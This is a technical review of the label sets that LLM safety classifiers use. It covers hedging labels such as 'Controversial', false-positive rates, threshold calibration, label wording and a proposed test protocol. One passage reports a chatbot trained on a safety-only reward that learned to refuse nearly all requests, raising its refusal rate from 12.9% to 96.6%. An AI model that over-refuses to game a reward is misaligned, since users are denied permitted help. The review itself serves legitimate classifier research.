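On ToxicChat, the same rule implies that fewer than 42% of the "Controversial" messages were toxic by the benchmark's labels. Strict mode can't detect fewer toxic messages than loose mode, so its lower score must come from additional false alarms. Rearranging the F1 formula gives the number of false alarms as (2/F1 − 1) × *TP* − *P*. Given the two published scores, strict mode must produce at least 34 more false alarms than loose mode per 100 toxic messages in the data. So a trained middle label can contain many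 messages that a benchmark labels harmless.

It is still unclear whether adding the label caused those false alarms or whether a two-label model would have raised them anyway. The Qwen Team trained a 4B version with and without the "Controversial" label, which is the closest thing to a direct comparison for guard models.

| Benchmark (prompts) | Two labels | Three labels, strict | Three labels, loose |
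|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| WildGuardTest | 87.7 | 88.5 | 84.5 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.0 | 99.5 | 96.9 |

In each row the two-label score is between the strict and loose scores, as it would be if strict mode had lowered the threshold and loose mode had raised it. On ToxicChat it is much closer to the strict score, so "Controversial" probably took in many existing false alarms and a smaller number of new ones from "Safe".

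SimpleSafetyTests contains only harmful prompts, so it can't measure false alarms, and its F1 scores convert directly into detection rates of about 98% with two labels, 99% in strict mode and 94% in loose mode.

A threshold shift doesn't explain every result. On two response benchmarks, the two-label model scored below both modes of the three-label model. On one of them, which tests classifiers on the written reasoning of other models, the scores were 77.1 with two labels, 82.5 in strict mode and 78.3 in loose mode. Learning the third label may have helped the model separate harmful texts from benign ones. The table gives only one score per model, so differences between training runs could also explain the gap.

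### No false alarms on plain requests

Qwen3Guard's results on the plain requests in the BELLS-O benchmark are the strongest evidence that a middle label doesn't always raise the false-positive rate. Waibl and colleagues found that the 8B version in strict mode detected 94.9% of harmful requests, the highest rate of any system they tested, and flagged none of the 300 benign ones. It also detected 95.8% of harmful chatbot answers, again with no false positives.

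In loose mode it would have detected only 82.3% of harmful requests and 88.8% of harmful answers. It labeled about 139 of the 1,100 harmful requests "controversial" and none of the benign ones, so loose mode would miss those 139 without preventing any false alarms. The smallest version, with 0.6 billion parameters, behaved similarly. It detected 92.7% of harmful requests in strict mode and 80.6% in loose mode, and its false positive rate in strict mode was 0.7%.

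The middle label may not be the reason for the low FPR. PolyGuard-Qwen flagged only 0.3% of the same benign requests while detecting 92.9% of the harmful ones, and many other systems also had FPRs below 1%. Zero out of 300 is also compatible with a true FPR of up to 1.3%.

These requests were designed to be unambiguous, so a model has little reason to give the benign ones a label meant for context-dependent content. Waibl and colleagues tested each guard model only on its main task, so Qwen3Guard never classified their benign requests in jailbreak wrappers. Training does not always prevent false positives on such inputs, since the dedicated jailbreak detectors they tested had a median FPR of 50.4% on them, compared with 14.2% for prompted general models. But those detectors were built to recognise attacks, so Qwen3Guard could do much better.

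Its results on XSTest don't settle the matter either, because the Qwen Team used that benchmark to test how well the model classifies chatbots' answers. An answer explaining how to stop a Python process can be plainly harmless even if the word "kill" in the question might have misled a classifier.

Other guard models' false-positive rates on harmless prompts that sound dangerous vary a lot. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a rate of 4.8% on XSTest for Arbiter, which has two labels. *PGuard* (2026) reports average rates for user queries on XSTest and OR-Bench, another set of harmless prompts that chatbots tend to refuse. The average was about 6% for one version of the paper's own guard, 14% to 15% for other versions, and 22% for a competitor called SIREN.

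*PGuard* also tested guards on real benign traffic. Its own versions flagged between 3.69% and 5.05% of user queries on average, and both Qwen3Guard variants in the comparison flagged more, well above the 0.0% on BELLS-O. These rates don't separate "Controversial" from "Unsafe", so the middle label's share of the false alarms is unknown. The counterexample holds for plainly benign requests, but there is no good evidence that it extends to requests that sound dangerous.

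### "Needs Caution" at NVIDIA

A year earlier, NVIDIA had tried a middle label in *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024), a dataset whose annotators could label a text "Safe", "Needs Caution" or one of several kinds of harm. NVIDIA added "Needs Caution" so that annotators wouldn't have to call ambiguous texts unsafe, which would lead a filter to block them. It became the second most common label, after "Safe", with 3,461 texts, or about 13% of the total.

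The researchers then trained two versions of Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta. They relabeled the "Needs Caution" training examples as unsafe for the defensive version and as safe for the permissive version.

| Test set | Defensive, F1 | Permissive, F1 | Defensive, AUPRC | Permissive, AUPRC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Aegis | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.941 | 0.941 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.844 | 0.847 |
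| ToxicChat | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.699 | 0.703 |

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well a model ranks harmful texts above benign ones across all thresholds. The two versions have almost the same AUPRC, but their F1 scores, which depend on one threshold, differ by up to 0.09. Whether "Needs Caution" counted as safe or unsafe in training therefore changed how readily the model flagged text but hardly changed how well it distinguished harmful texts from benign ones.

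The defensive version's advantage on Aegis also comes partly from the scoring. According to *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings* (2024), evaluations on Aegis always count the ambiguous texts as unsafe. The test set has 639 unsafe texts and 148 ambiguous ones. A permissive model that flagged exactly the 639 unsafe texts would follow its policy perfectly but get an F1 score of only 0.90.

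The same convention may explain part of Qwen3Guard's strict-mode advantage on Aegis, because strict mode would be matching Qwen3Guard's middle label with Aegis's. The advantage shrinks from 15.4 points on Aegis to 3.6 on its successor, Aegis2.0. Annotators for Aegis2.0 could still choose "Needs Caution", but NVIDIA reduced their labels to safe or unsafe by majority vote and trained a guard with only those two answers.

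NVIDIA's Cosmos, a system that generates video, uses the older defensive model to screen prompts. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) lists 11 categories of harm that lead to a block and treats everything else as safe. "Needs Caution" isn't on the list, so a prompt with only that label would pass, even though the model was trained with the label counted as unsafe. Anyone who knew only that Cosmos had a "defensive" filter could easily assume that it blocks these prompts.

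Ghosh and colleagues report that their models used "Needs Caution" on many borderline texts in OpenAI's moderation set but very rarely on SimpleSafetyTests, where every prompt is clearly dangerous. Qwen3Guard gave its middle label to an eighth of the clearly harmful requests in BELLS-O. An operator who counted these similar-sounding labels as safe would therefore take a different risk with each.

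### Other rules for counting middle answers

Researchers also use guard models to judge whether an attack has made a chatbot produce something harmful. Counting a middle label as unsafe then makes the chatbot look less safe. *Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026) uses Qwen3Guard this way and counts both "Unsafe" and "Controversial" as successful attacks. It labels a multi-turn conversation "Controversial" if at least one turn has that label and none is "Unsafe".

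This second rule makes errors accumulate. The conversations in one of its benchmarks average almost five user turns. If a judge wrongly labeled 1% of safe turns "Controversial", independently each time, it would mislabel nearly 5% of safe conversations of that length. An operator who flags a user after any one suspicious message would see the same effect.

A numerical scale needs a cutoff. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people rated 6,642 chatbot answers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (full compliance with a harmful request), and the researchers counted any answer rated 3 or higher as harmful. A 3 means partial compliance, where the answer contains some relevant information but also serious caveats or incomplete instructions, so this cutoff is a form of strict counting. In a check of 90 ratings, reviewers agreed 95% of the time on whether an answer was at least a 3. That supports the cutoff,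 but it doesn't show that people can reliably tell a 3 from a 4, which would matter to an operator who wanted to tolerate partial compliance.

A middle label is sometimes only a fallback for the software. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) sent the same 90 risky prompts to chatbots 100 times each and had a judge label the answers. Any label other than "safe and coherent" counted as a failure, including "unknown". The judge never used "unknown" at the main setting, so counting it as a failure had no effect on the results.

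Google's Gemma 3N failed more often than OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B under three definitions of failure, but the size of the difference depended mostly on which labels counted as failures. If only harmful answers count, Gemma failed 4.25 times as often. Adding answers that should have been refusals raises the ratio to 11.37, and adding gibberish as well lowers it to 2.49, because GPT-OSS produced far more gibberish. Broadwater published the rate for each label, so readers can apply their own definition.

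A counting rule can affect how a chatbot behaves. The Qwen Team trained a small chatbot with a reward that it received only when Qwen3Guard labelled its output "Safe", so "Controversial" outputs got no reward. Its refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. A second reward that also valued helpfulness and penalised refusals brought the rate down to 5.3%. The lack of a penalty for refusals was probably the main cause of the rise, since refusing was always the most reliable way to get the first reward.

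### Whether a middle label records a real dispute

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three reasons people may disagree about a text: mistakes about the task, unclear policies and differences in values. Better instructions can fix mistakes, and a clearer policy can settle ambiguous cases. Only differences in values would remain after both, and these are the best candidates for a label such as "controversial".

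To find out why annotators disagreed, the researchers recorded which concepts appeared in each text, such as a weapon or a refusal. They then fitted simple rules to each annotator's labels, for example that a text is unsafe if two particular concepts occur together. Comparing these rules with ones fitted to experts' labels showed where an annotator's policy differed. The method doesn't rely on people's explanations of their own choices, which can be unreliable, but the rules are only approximations. In tests on five language models, they correctly predicted between 71% and 83% of the models' labels.

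The human data came from DICES, in which 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations with a chatbot. Some raters called a conversation unsafe because the user had written something harmful, although the task was to judge the chatbot's answer. If these ratings became "controversial" labels, a guard model would learn to flag safe refusals because raters had misunderstood the task. Others objected when a chatbot changed the subject without refusing or correcting the user. The policy didn't say whether changing the subject was enough, so a clearer policy might have removed that disagreement.

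Differences in values are harder to remove. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth was flat, and the chatbot replied kindly before asking about Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to consider this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. A majority vote would hide this split by giving the conversation a single label. Oesterling and colleagues found that majority voting hid some concerns of most demographic groups.

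Neither Qwen3Guard nor Aegis measured this kind of dispute directly. Qwen3Guard's two classifiers learned from the same labels, many of which came from a vote among models. If those labels consistently favored one side of an issue that divides people, both classifiers would learn that side and agree. They might also disagree about a text that people find easy to label, because the text is unusual. "Controversial" therefore marks texts near a model's boundary. These may not be the texts people dispute, since Yadav found that a model's uncertainty had almost no relation to disagreement among human raters.

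In Aegis, an annotator who was unsure or lacked context chose "Needs Caution". Two annotators who were certain but disagreed would have had no reason to use it. Agreement among the annotators was only about 74%, so the label may have missed a lot of disagreement.

The benchmark results give the "Controversial" label some indirect support. Fewer than 42% of the texts with that label were harmful on ToxicChat, compared with more than 38% on Aegis. These ranges overlap, so the true shares could be similar, although the size of the swings in F1 makes that unlikely. The benchmarks also contain different texts, so annotators would have to apply both policies to the same messages to show that the policies disagree.

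Language models also disagree with each other. When Oesterling and colleagues had five models label chatbot answers about drugs and weapons as safe or unsafe, any two disagreed on 10% to 20% of the answers. An operator who switches models could therefore see many labels change, even without a middle label.

### Why a trained label differs from a prompted one

A prompted classifier has to infer what "controversial" means from the word itself and perhaps a sentence of explanation. Even with Qwen3Guard's definitions in its prompt, a general model lacks Qwen3Guard's training, which used a large number of examples, including many safe texts that resemble harmful ones. The Qwen Team paired prompts such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake" so that the model would not learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of harm.

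Training also affects whether hedging carries a smaller penalty than other errors. In the earlier model of error penalties, a classifier hedges on probably harmless messages if the assumed penalty for hedging is small. Ordinary training on labelled examples doesn't make that penalty smaller. If the correct label is "Safe", the loss depends only on how much probability the model gave to "Safe", so moving the rest from "Unsafe" to "Controversial" doesn't reduce it. The model learns to choose "Controversial" when that is the most probable label for similar texts in its training data. A model that is only prompted has to infer the penalty for hedging.

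Even so, training doesn't fix how much the middle label covers. The Qwen Team also built a streaming version of Qwen3Guard, which classifies a chatbot's answer word by word as it appears and can classify prompts too. On ToxicChat prompts, the gap between the strict and loose F1 scores is 13.9 points for the ordinary 8B model and 4.8 for the streaming one. The operator can choose strict or loose mode but can't easily change what the label covers. Someone who defines the label in a prompt can change it with a sentence, but with much less certainty about how the model will use it.

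## Choosing and testing a label set

The simplest way to keep benign messages out of a hedging label is not to offer one. The FPR then doesn't depend on how hedged messages are counted. In BELLS-O, eight of nine general models kept their FPR on plain requests below 1% with only two labels. But two labels don't show how close each decision was, so a message that the model nearly labelled "harmful" looks the same in the operator's records as a request for a cake recipe.

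### A separate score for doubt

An operator can recover that information by collecting a score along with the label. A message can then keep the label "benign" while its score shows uncertainty. Asking for the score in a second query is safer, because adding the request to the first prompt could change the labels.

Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Confidence Evaluation Measures in Zero-Shot CSS Classification*, tested several such scores on three older models. They sorted each model's answers from least to most confident and measured how quickly a reviewer working in that order would find the mistakes. A random order would score about 50. Sorting by the confidence the models gave when asked for a number from 0 to 100 scored 55.0 on average, and sorting by the gap between the log probabilities of the two most likely labels scored 64.2. Stated confidence was useful for GPT-4o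 but close to random for the two smaller models.

Scores that a model writes out also tend to be coarse. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o for the probability that an email was phishing. Across nearly 40,000 emails, Claude used only 11 different values and GPT-4o only 10, and neither gave a value between 0.3 and 0.7. With so few values, an operator can't set a threshold precisely.

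### Reading the probabilities of the labels

Software can get a finer score from some models without prompting for one. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so software can read the probabilities of the label tokens at the point where the label belongs. *NL-PAC* (2026) does this for a moderation prompt, keeping only the permitted labels and rescaling their probabilities to add up to one.

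Suppose "harmful" has a probability of 0.12, "benign" has 0.48, and other words share the remaining 0.40. Rescaling the two labels' probabilities to sum to 1 gives "harmful" 0.12/0.60, or 0.2. The model would normally answer "benign", but an operator who wants more caution can flag every input for which the rescaled probability of "harmful" is above 0.15. If a label consists of several tokens, the software multiplies the tokens' probabilities.

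Some providers don't reveal these probabilities. If the model reasons before answering, the probabilities depend on the reasoning it happened to write. The operator still needs data to choose the threshold, because a value of 0.2 doesn't mean that one in five such messages is harmful.

Known benign messages are enough to control the FPR. The operator scores them and sets the threshold so that only the desired share of them lies above it. Bista and colleagues used a version called conformal calibration. If *k* of *n* benign examples score at least as high as a new message, the software calculates

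*p* = (1 + *k*)/(*n* + 1)

and flags the message if *p* is no higher than the target FPR. With 2,000 benign examples and a target of 1%, it flags a message only if at most 19 of the examples scored as high. The chance of flagging a new benign message is then at most 1%, averaged over possible sets of examples, provided that new messages resemble the old ones.

With a threshold chosen on ordinary validation data, Claude's false-positive rate (FPR) on new emails was 4.0%, four times the target. Conformal calibration lowered it to 0.8%, but the detection rate fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. The same calibration lowered GPT-4o's detection rate from 88.7% to 56.4%. GPT-4o gave few distinct scores, so no threshold came close to the target FPR and a much stricter one had to be used. Averaging three randomised GPT-4o runs gave more distinct scores than a single randomised run and raised the detection rate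 from 28.5% to 73.2%, while the FPR stayed at about 0.5%.

Tied scores caused a smaller loss in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026). Kimi K3 was allowed to flag 1% of benign records but flagged only 23 of 3,846, leaving about 40% of the allowance unused.

The guarantee weakens when the traffic changes. Bista and colleagues calibrated a classifier on one collection of legitimate emails with a target of flagging 1%, but it flagged 2.1% of another collection. They recommend calibrating on at least 1,000 benign examples and recalibrating after any change to the model or prompt, which would include a change to the label set.

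An operator may also want a guarantee that holds for the particular calibration set it collected, not just on average over possible sets. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives a bound under which, with 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the true FPR exceeds the target by at most about 4.3 percentage points. The bound is probably pessimistic, but it shows how little a small calibration set can guarantee. Neither method limits how many harmful messages the classifier misses.

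### Good rankings with bad labels

Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, measured how much accuracy a classifier can lose when its threshold is badly placed. They tested 14 small open models that process both images and text. One benchmark has 600 pairs of photographs, with the same request for both photographs in a pair. In one pair, somebody asks for camera settings for photographing trains, from above a rail yard in the first scene and while standing on the track in the second. Qwen3.5-2B gave "UNSAFE" a probability of 8.5% for the first scene and 26.9% for the second. The model ranked the scenes correctly but labelled both safe because both probabilities were below 50%.

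Qwen3.5-2B ranked the unsafe scene higher in 88.0% of the pairs but labelled both scenes correctly in 40.0%. The 48-point gap overstates the threshold problem, because getting two labels right is harder than getting one comparison right. Random scores would rank half the pairs correctly but would label both scenes correctly in at most about a quarter of them.

A fairer comparison is with the share of individual scenes the model labelled correctly, 69.8%. Barrios and Barrios split the remaining gap of 18.2 points into three parts. The best single threshold would raise accuracy to 79.0%, closing about half of the gap. Another 6.9 points come from overlap between the scores of safe and unsafe scenes, which no threshold can fix. The last 2.1 points come from scores that are comparable within a pair but not across pairs. In a more cautious estimate, a shared threshold chosen on half of the data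 and tested on the other half closed 32% to 45% of the gap for the two models that ranked best.

The benchmark has a flaw, since a rule based only on image size labels 82.3% of the scenes correctly. Making all the images the same size hardly changed the two best models' rankings, so those models weren't relying on image size.

These models had only two labels, and the train example is a miss rather than a false alarm. The result still matters for label sets because the prompt's wording moved the threshold. When Barrios and Barrios reworded the prompt, the part of Qwen3.5-2B's gap that a better threshold could close ranged from 1.5 to 10.3 points. If the false positive rate rises after a change of labels, an operator may therefore be able to undo much of the rise by moving the threshold instead of rewriting the labels.

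### Calibration without labelled examples

Barrios and Barrios also tried a method that needs no labelled data. It averages the scores in a batch of inputs and flags every input above that average as unsafe. On batches with equal numbers of safe and unsafe scenes, this raised Qwen3.5-2B's accuracy from 69.8% to 76.9%. It raised LFM2.5-VL-3B's accuracy from 72.8% to 79.0%, nearly the highest that any single threshold could achieve.

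The method worked badly for models that ranked poorly, and made three of the five weakest less accurate. Its benefit also depended on how common unsafe scenes were. On the benchmark with the train example, it typically recovered 66% of the possible gain when half of the scenes were unsafe, but only 31% when a tenth were. On another benchmark, the recovery fell from 18% to −10%, which means the method made results worse.

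A chatbot's traffic is much less balanced than that. If 1% of messages are harmful, the average score is almost the same as the average for benign messages, so the method could flag about half of the benign messages. The opposite error occurred when Barrios and Barrios used batches containing only unsafe scenes, and a combination of two models flagged only about half of them.

They also set a threshold using labelled unsafe scenes. With that threshold, the model missed about 10% of unsafe scenes but flagged between 35% and 80% of safe ones, depending on the benchmark. A threshold can hold either misses or false alarms at a chosen level, but the other rate then depends on how well the model separates the two classes.

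### Labels with observable conditions

A hedging label that describes something a reader can check is better than "potentially harmful", which requires a guess about everything somebody could do with an answer. Willner and Chakrabarti's example hate-speech policy has a label for hateful language inside a passage that isn't hateful as a whole, such as an account of an incident. An operator could also define "needs context" to apply only when a message refers to an attachment or earlier message that the classifier can't see. With labels like these, the operator knows what kind of message gets each label and can choose a suitable action.

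OpenAI's guide recommends four to six short examples near the boundary, and warns that words such as "generally" and "usually" can increase false positives. This advice comes from practice, and the guide gives no error rates to support it.

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models rate the toxicity of 521 sentences and compared the ratings with those of human annotators. When the models used a scale from −3 to 3, their ratings were too high by an average of 0.31 points, after conversion to a seven-point scale. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that the models treated 0 as "neutral", although it means moderately toxic on this scale. The error shrank when longer prompts explained the values. Defining a hedging label in the prompt might similarly keep models from applying it to harmless messages.

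Definitions don't always help. *Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared automated judgements with human labels for 236 chatbot answers. A model called Hy3 agreed with the human labels on 87.3% of the answers when it had a generic safety prompt. With a definition of the relevant category of harm, including examples of safe behaviour, it agreed on 86.9%, one answer fewer. Agreement rose to 95.3% when Hy3 had a checklist for the specific request, naming each harm an answer might contain and the exceptions to it. Two other models also did better with the checklists.

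The checklists average about 4,000 characters, and a model has to write a new one for every request. That is practical for a benchmark but expensive for live traffic. Most of the requests were harmful by design, so the study doesn't show how checklists would affect the false positive rate on everyday questions.

### Separate questions for topic and harm

A model may label a message "potentially harmful" because its topic is sensitive, even if the sender wants nothing harmful. An operator can separate topic from intent by asking first whether the message concerns weapons, drugs or another listed topic, and then whether the sender seeks help with a listed harm. The operator flags the message only if the second answer is "yes". For the question about storing bleach, the answers would be "yes" and "no".

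The checklists in *Beyond Binary Labels* similarly separate an answer's usefulness rating from its safety rating, so the judge doesn't have to call an unhelpful answer unsafe. Li, Huang and colleagues didn't test the checklists without this separation, so its share of the improvement is unknown.

Asking separate questions about topic and harm costs more than asking one question, especially if each goes in its own call. Putting both in one call is cheaper, but a model that has just answered "yes" about the topic may be more likely to answer "yes" about the harm.

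### Stating what errors cost

Prompt writers can also specify how serious each error is instead of leaving the model to infer it. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, tested this with descriptions of patients. They asked each model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, whether to recommend it. In some prompts, they added that missing an emergency was, for example, five times as serious as an unnecessary referral. They then compared the decisions with the probabilities to work out the relative weight each model had in effect given the two errors.

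The more capable GPT and DeepSeek configurations followed the stated ratio closely. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly responded to it when reasoning was off. Claude models moved in the right direction but not far enough. When the prompt gave no ratio, the models behaved as if given quite different ratios, so changing the model can change the threshold even with the same prompt.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that small models responded much more to the available answers than to the stated confidence threshold. Moon gave factual questions to 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt told them to abstain if their chance of being right was below 75%, and on average they abstained on 20% of the questions. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place,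 the abstention rate fell by 0.8 percentage points when the threshold rose from 50% to 90%, although a higher threshold should have led to more abstentions.

Poor estimates of their own accuracy were only part of these models' problem. Even when Moon gave them the probability that a proposed answer was correct, they hardly used the threshold, scoring 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means following it exactly.

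The two studies also used different tasks, so model size may not be the only reason their results differ. An operator can state in one sentence how much worse one kind of error is than the other, then check the effect by running the same messages with two very different ratios. If the flags barely change, the operator should set the threshold outside the model, as Yamin and colleagues also suggest.

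### A second pass or lenient counting

An operator who keeps a hedging label can send the hedged messages to a second prompt that allows only "benign" and "harmful". The final FPR and detection rate must fall between the strict and lenient figures. In the invented table at the start, if the second pass flagged 5 of the 40 hedged benign messages and 45 of the 60 hedged harmful ones, the FPR would be 1.5% and the detection rate 94.5%. Under strict counting, they are 5% and 96%.

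A second pass requires few extra model calls if hedges are rare. But it may add little if it uses the same model and the same information, since the operator could have used the two-label prompt from the start. It is more likely to help if the second prompt includes the earlier conversation or goes to a stronger model. OpenAI uses a similar sequence, in which small classifiers catch most relevant content and pass it to a reasoning model. The second prompt shouldn't mention the first label, because that could make the model more suspicious.

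Lenient counting is even simpler, but it misses more harm. On the 236 answers in *Beyond Binary Labels*, Qwen3Guard agreed with the human labels 87.3% of the time in strict mode and 80.9% in loose mode. Lenient counting suits an operator who is still learning which answers get a hedging label, as long as the "harmful" label alone flags enough of the harm.

### The words, their order and their length

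Even a prompt with only two labels needs good words for them. Li, Zhao and Scarton (2024, *Label Set Optimization via Activation Distribution Kurtosis for Zero-Shot Classification*) tested synonyms for the labels on nine datasets in which a model decides whether a text supports or opposes something. The main models were Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5-xl. Performance was measured by F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and was usually averaged equally over the classes.

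Scores with the best and worst label words differed by more than 0.1 for every model and dataset, and by more than 0.2 on over half of the datasets. The largest gap was for Llama 3.1, which scored between 0.300 and 0.898 on one two-class dataset, depending on the label words. These gaps are between the extremes of many label sets, so a typical change of wording would matter less. Some words also made a model favour one answer. With the labels "support", "deny" and "neither", Flan-T5 answered "support" almost every time on one dataset.

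Reordering the labels had little effect on average. Reordering a good set never improved results by as much as 0.1 and sometimes worsened them by more than 0.2, while reordering a poor set could help considerably. Using longer labels, such as "agree with the claim" instead of "agree", also had little effect on average, although individual results moved by 0.2 in either direction.

The researchers then developed a way to choose labels without knowing the right answers. It runs 100 texts through the model with each candidate set, measures the kurtosis of the activations in the last layer, which is high when a few values are extreme, and picks the set with the lowest kurtosis. For Llama 3 on one dataset, this raised F1 from 0.55 with the original labels to 0.77. The method isn't reliable enough to replace a test, since it lowered the score of a larger Flan-T5 model by 0.14 on another dataset.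 The best label words depended more on the model than on the dataset.

Li, Zhao and Scarton didn't test safety labels or report an FPR, and their models are old. Later studies agree that wording matters but find limits to the effect:

- *SALSA* (2025) reports large differences between label tokens when a model has had no training on the task, and suggests that a token whose ordinary meaning conflicts with its assigned one can confuse the model.
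- In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of illegal advertising, a model with labelled examples in a two-class prompt relied mainly on the examples and less on the meaning of the label words. Removing the labels from the examples sharply raised the FPR.
- *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that labels written for a particular topic improve the classification of responses to misinformation, but not equally for every topic.

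The prompt may mainly affect which errors current models make. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had their ten models judge whether 600 answers to difficult questions were correct. Average accuracy was 96.5%, and more detailed prompts hardly changed it. But with those prompts, the share of errors in which a model accepted a wrong answer fell by 28.9 points. That is a difference of only about six answers, since the models made about 21 errors per 600, but it resembles a threshold shift.

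### Reasons to keep a hedging label

The best argument for a hedging label is that it can direct human reviewers to the cases where they are most useful. In one of Farr and colleagues' tests, checking the 20% of answers with the lowest confidence found about half the errors. A hedging label can also mark messages on which the operator's policy is disputed, so that the classifier doesn't settle the dispute alone.

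Forcing a choice also loses information. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) examines this problem with 200 online comments that people had rated for toxicity. It assumes that some share of the people who chose "no or unsure" would have called the comment toxic if they had been free to answer differently, though it doesn't measure that share. If the share is large enough, the verdict on a comment changes. The analysis shows how forced answers can make raters look more certain than they are.

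The difficulty is the number of reviews. In the earlier example of 100,000 messages, there would be 3,960 benign hedges and only 60 harmful ones. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them would take about 33 hours, or more than four working days for one person. A reviewer would find about one harmful message every half hour.

A score gives the operator more control over this workload than a hedging label does. Reviewers could check the 500 unflagged messages with the highest scores, which would take about four hours, and the number would stay at 500 after a model update. With a hedging label, the length of the queue depends on how often the model uses that label. A score also shows how close each decision was, which a forced choice would hide.

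A score is less useful for disputed policies because, as Yadav found, a model's uncertainty may have little to do with disagreement among people. A score also can't show a reviewer that an attachment is missing. These are the strongest reasons to keep a hedging label, as long as its definition is narrow and somebody has time to read the items given that label.

### A test another team could run

A direct test of a hedging label needs five runs, with prompts that differ only in their labels:

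| Labels | Purpose |
|---|---|
| benign, harmful | baseline |
| benign, harmful (again) | changes due to chance |
| benign, cerulean, harmful | effect of a longer list |
| benign, uncertain, harmful | effect of a label for doubt |
| benign, potentially harmful, harmful | effect of a label for suspicion |

"Cerulean" is a meaningless control, so these instructions, unlike those in the earlier experiment with random words, must not mention an undetermined answer. If the model labels many more benign messages "uncertain" than "cerulean", the label's meaning matters, not just the length of the list. A sixth prompt with two hedging labels would also be worthwhile, because *Label-Wording Augmentation in a Typed-Decision Encoder* (2026) warns that testing wording with only one number of labels can misstate its effect.

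The inputs should include plainly benign messages, benign messages that sound dangerous, and harmful ones, perhaps 1,000 of each. At least two people should label them without seeing any model's answer. The team should report results for the two benign groups separately.

The team should run every message through each prompt five times. For each prompt, it should publish the full table of three labels by two true classes, with an extra row for unreadable answers. To calculate a rate, it can apply strict or lenient counting to each answer and then take the majority of the five results for each message. Pooling all the answers instead would make the results look more precise than they are, because five answers to the same message are not independent.

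Because every prompt sees the same messages, McNemar's test is suitable for comparing them. It ignores messages that both prompts treat alike and asks whether the changes go mostly in one direction. Suppose the "uncertain" prompt under strict counting flags eight benign messages that the baseline passes, and the baseline flags one that the other prompt passes. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur with probability

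2 × (1 + 9)/2⁹ ≈ 0.039.

This is below the usual limit of 0.05, but a team comparing three new prompts with the baseline should use a stricter limit of about 0.017. The same test on the harmful messages shows whether the detection rate changed.

A result of zero false alarms also needs a margin of error. The Wilson 95% limit is the highest true rate *p* for which the observed rate is no more than 1.96 standard errors away. If none of *n* messages raises a flag, the limit satisfies

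*p* = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

which gives *p* = 1.96²/(*n* + 1.96²). For 300 messages, this is 3.84/303.84, or about 1.3%. A classifier with no false alarms in such a test could still raise more than 1,200 a day on 99,000 benign messages. With 1,000 messages the limit falls to about 0.4%, and getting it down to 0.1% takes about 3,840.

The last step is to find out whether a higher FPR comes from a threshold shift or from the classifier getting worse at telling the classes apart. Suppose the two-label prompt has an FPR of 2% and a detection rate of 85%, and adding "uncertain" under strict counting raises them to 8% and 91%. The team can use the label probabilities to lower the two-label threshold until that prompt also detects 91% of harmful messages. If the two-label FPR is then about 8%, adding "uncertain" only shifted the threshold. If it is 4%, the added label made the classifier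 worse at telling the classes apart, and if it is 12%, the label made it better.

The team should choose the new threshold on one half of the messages and compare the rates on the other half. If the provider doesn't reveal probabilities, the share of repeated runs in which the classifier flags a message can serve as a rough score, though five runs allow only six values.

### One prompt rewritten

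The following four-label prompt is invented, but it combines several of the problems above:

> You are a careful safety reviewer. Decide how risky the message below is and whether it could generally be misused. Choose one label: safe, uncertain, potentially harmful, harmful. If in doubt, choose the more cautious label.
>
> Message: [text of the message]

A version for a general household chatbot could read:

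> Decide whether the message below meets a condition for "harmful". Answer with exactly one of these labels: benign, harmful.
>
> benign: Any message that meets none of the conditions below. This includes questions about safety, first aid, news or fiction, figures of speech, and ordinary questions whose answers somebody could misuse.
>
> harmful: The message (1) threatens a person, (2) asks for help injuring a person, or (3) asks for help getting into a home, device or account without the owner's permission.
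>
> If the message does not show that a condition is met, answer "benign".
>
> Examples:
> "Which cleaning products are dangerous to mix?" – benign
> "What can I mix to make my neighbour ill?" – harmful
> "I forgot the code to my phone. How do I reset it?" – benign
> "How do I read my wife's messages without her knowing?" – harmful
>
> Message: [text of the message]

The old question was about how risky the message was, which was vague because almost any message carries some risk, and the word "generally" made it vaguer. The new question is about conditions in the message instead. The new prompt also omits the opening description of a careful reviewer because it encouraged caution without specifying how much.

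The label set no longer includes "uncertain". The operator can instead measure doubt from the label probabilities and send the highest-scoring unflagged messages to reviewers. If doubt often comes from missing context, the software should include the earlier messages in the prompt.

The label "potentially harmful" is also gone. Under the new definitions, the requests it covered are "harmful" if they meet a named condition and "benign" if they are ordinary questions with a possible misuse. An operator who wants to track sensitive topics can ask about them in a separate prompt whose answers are never used to flag a request.

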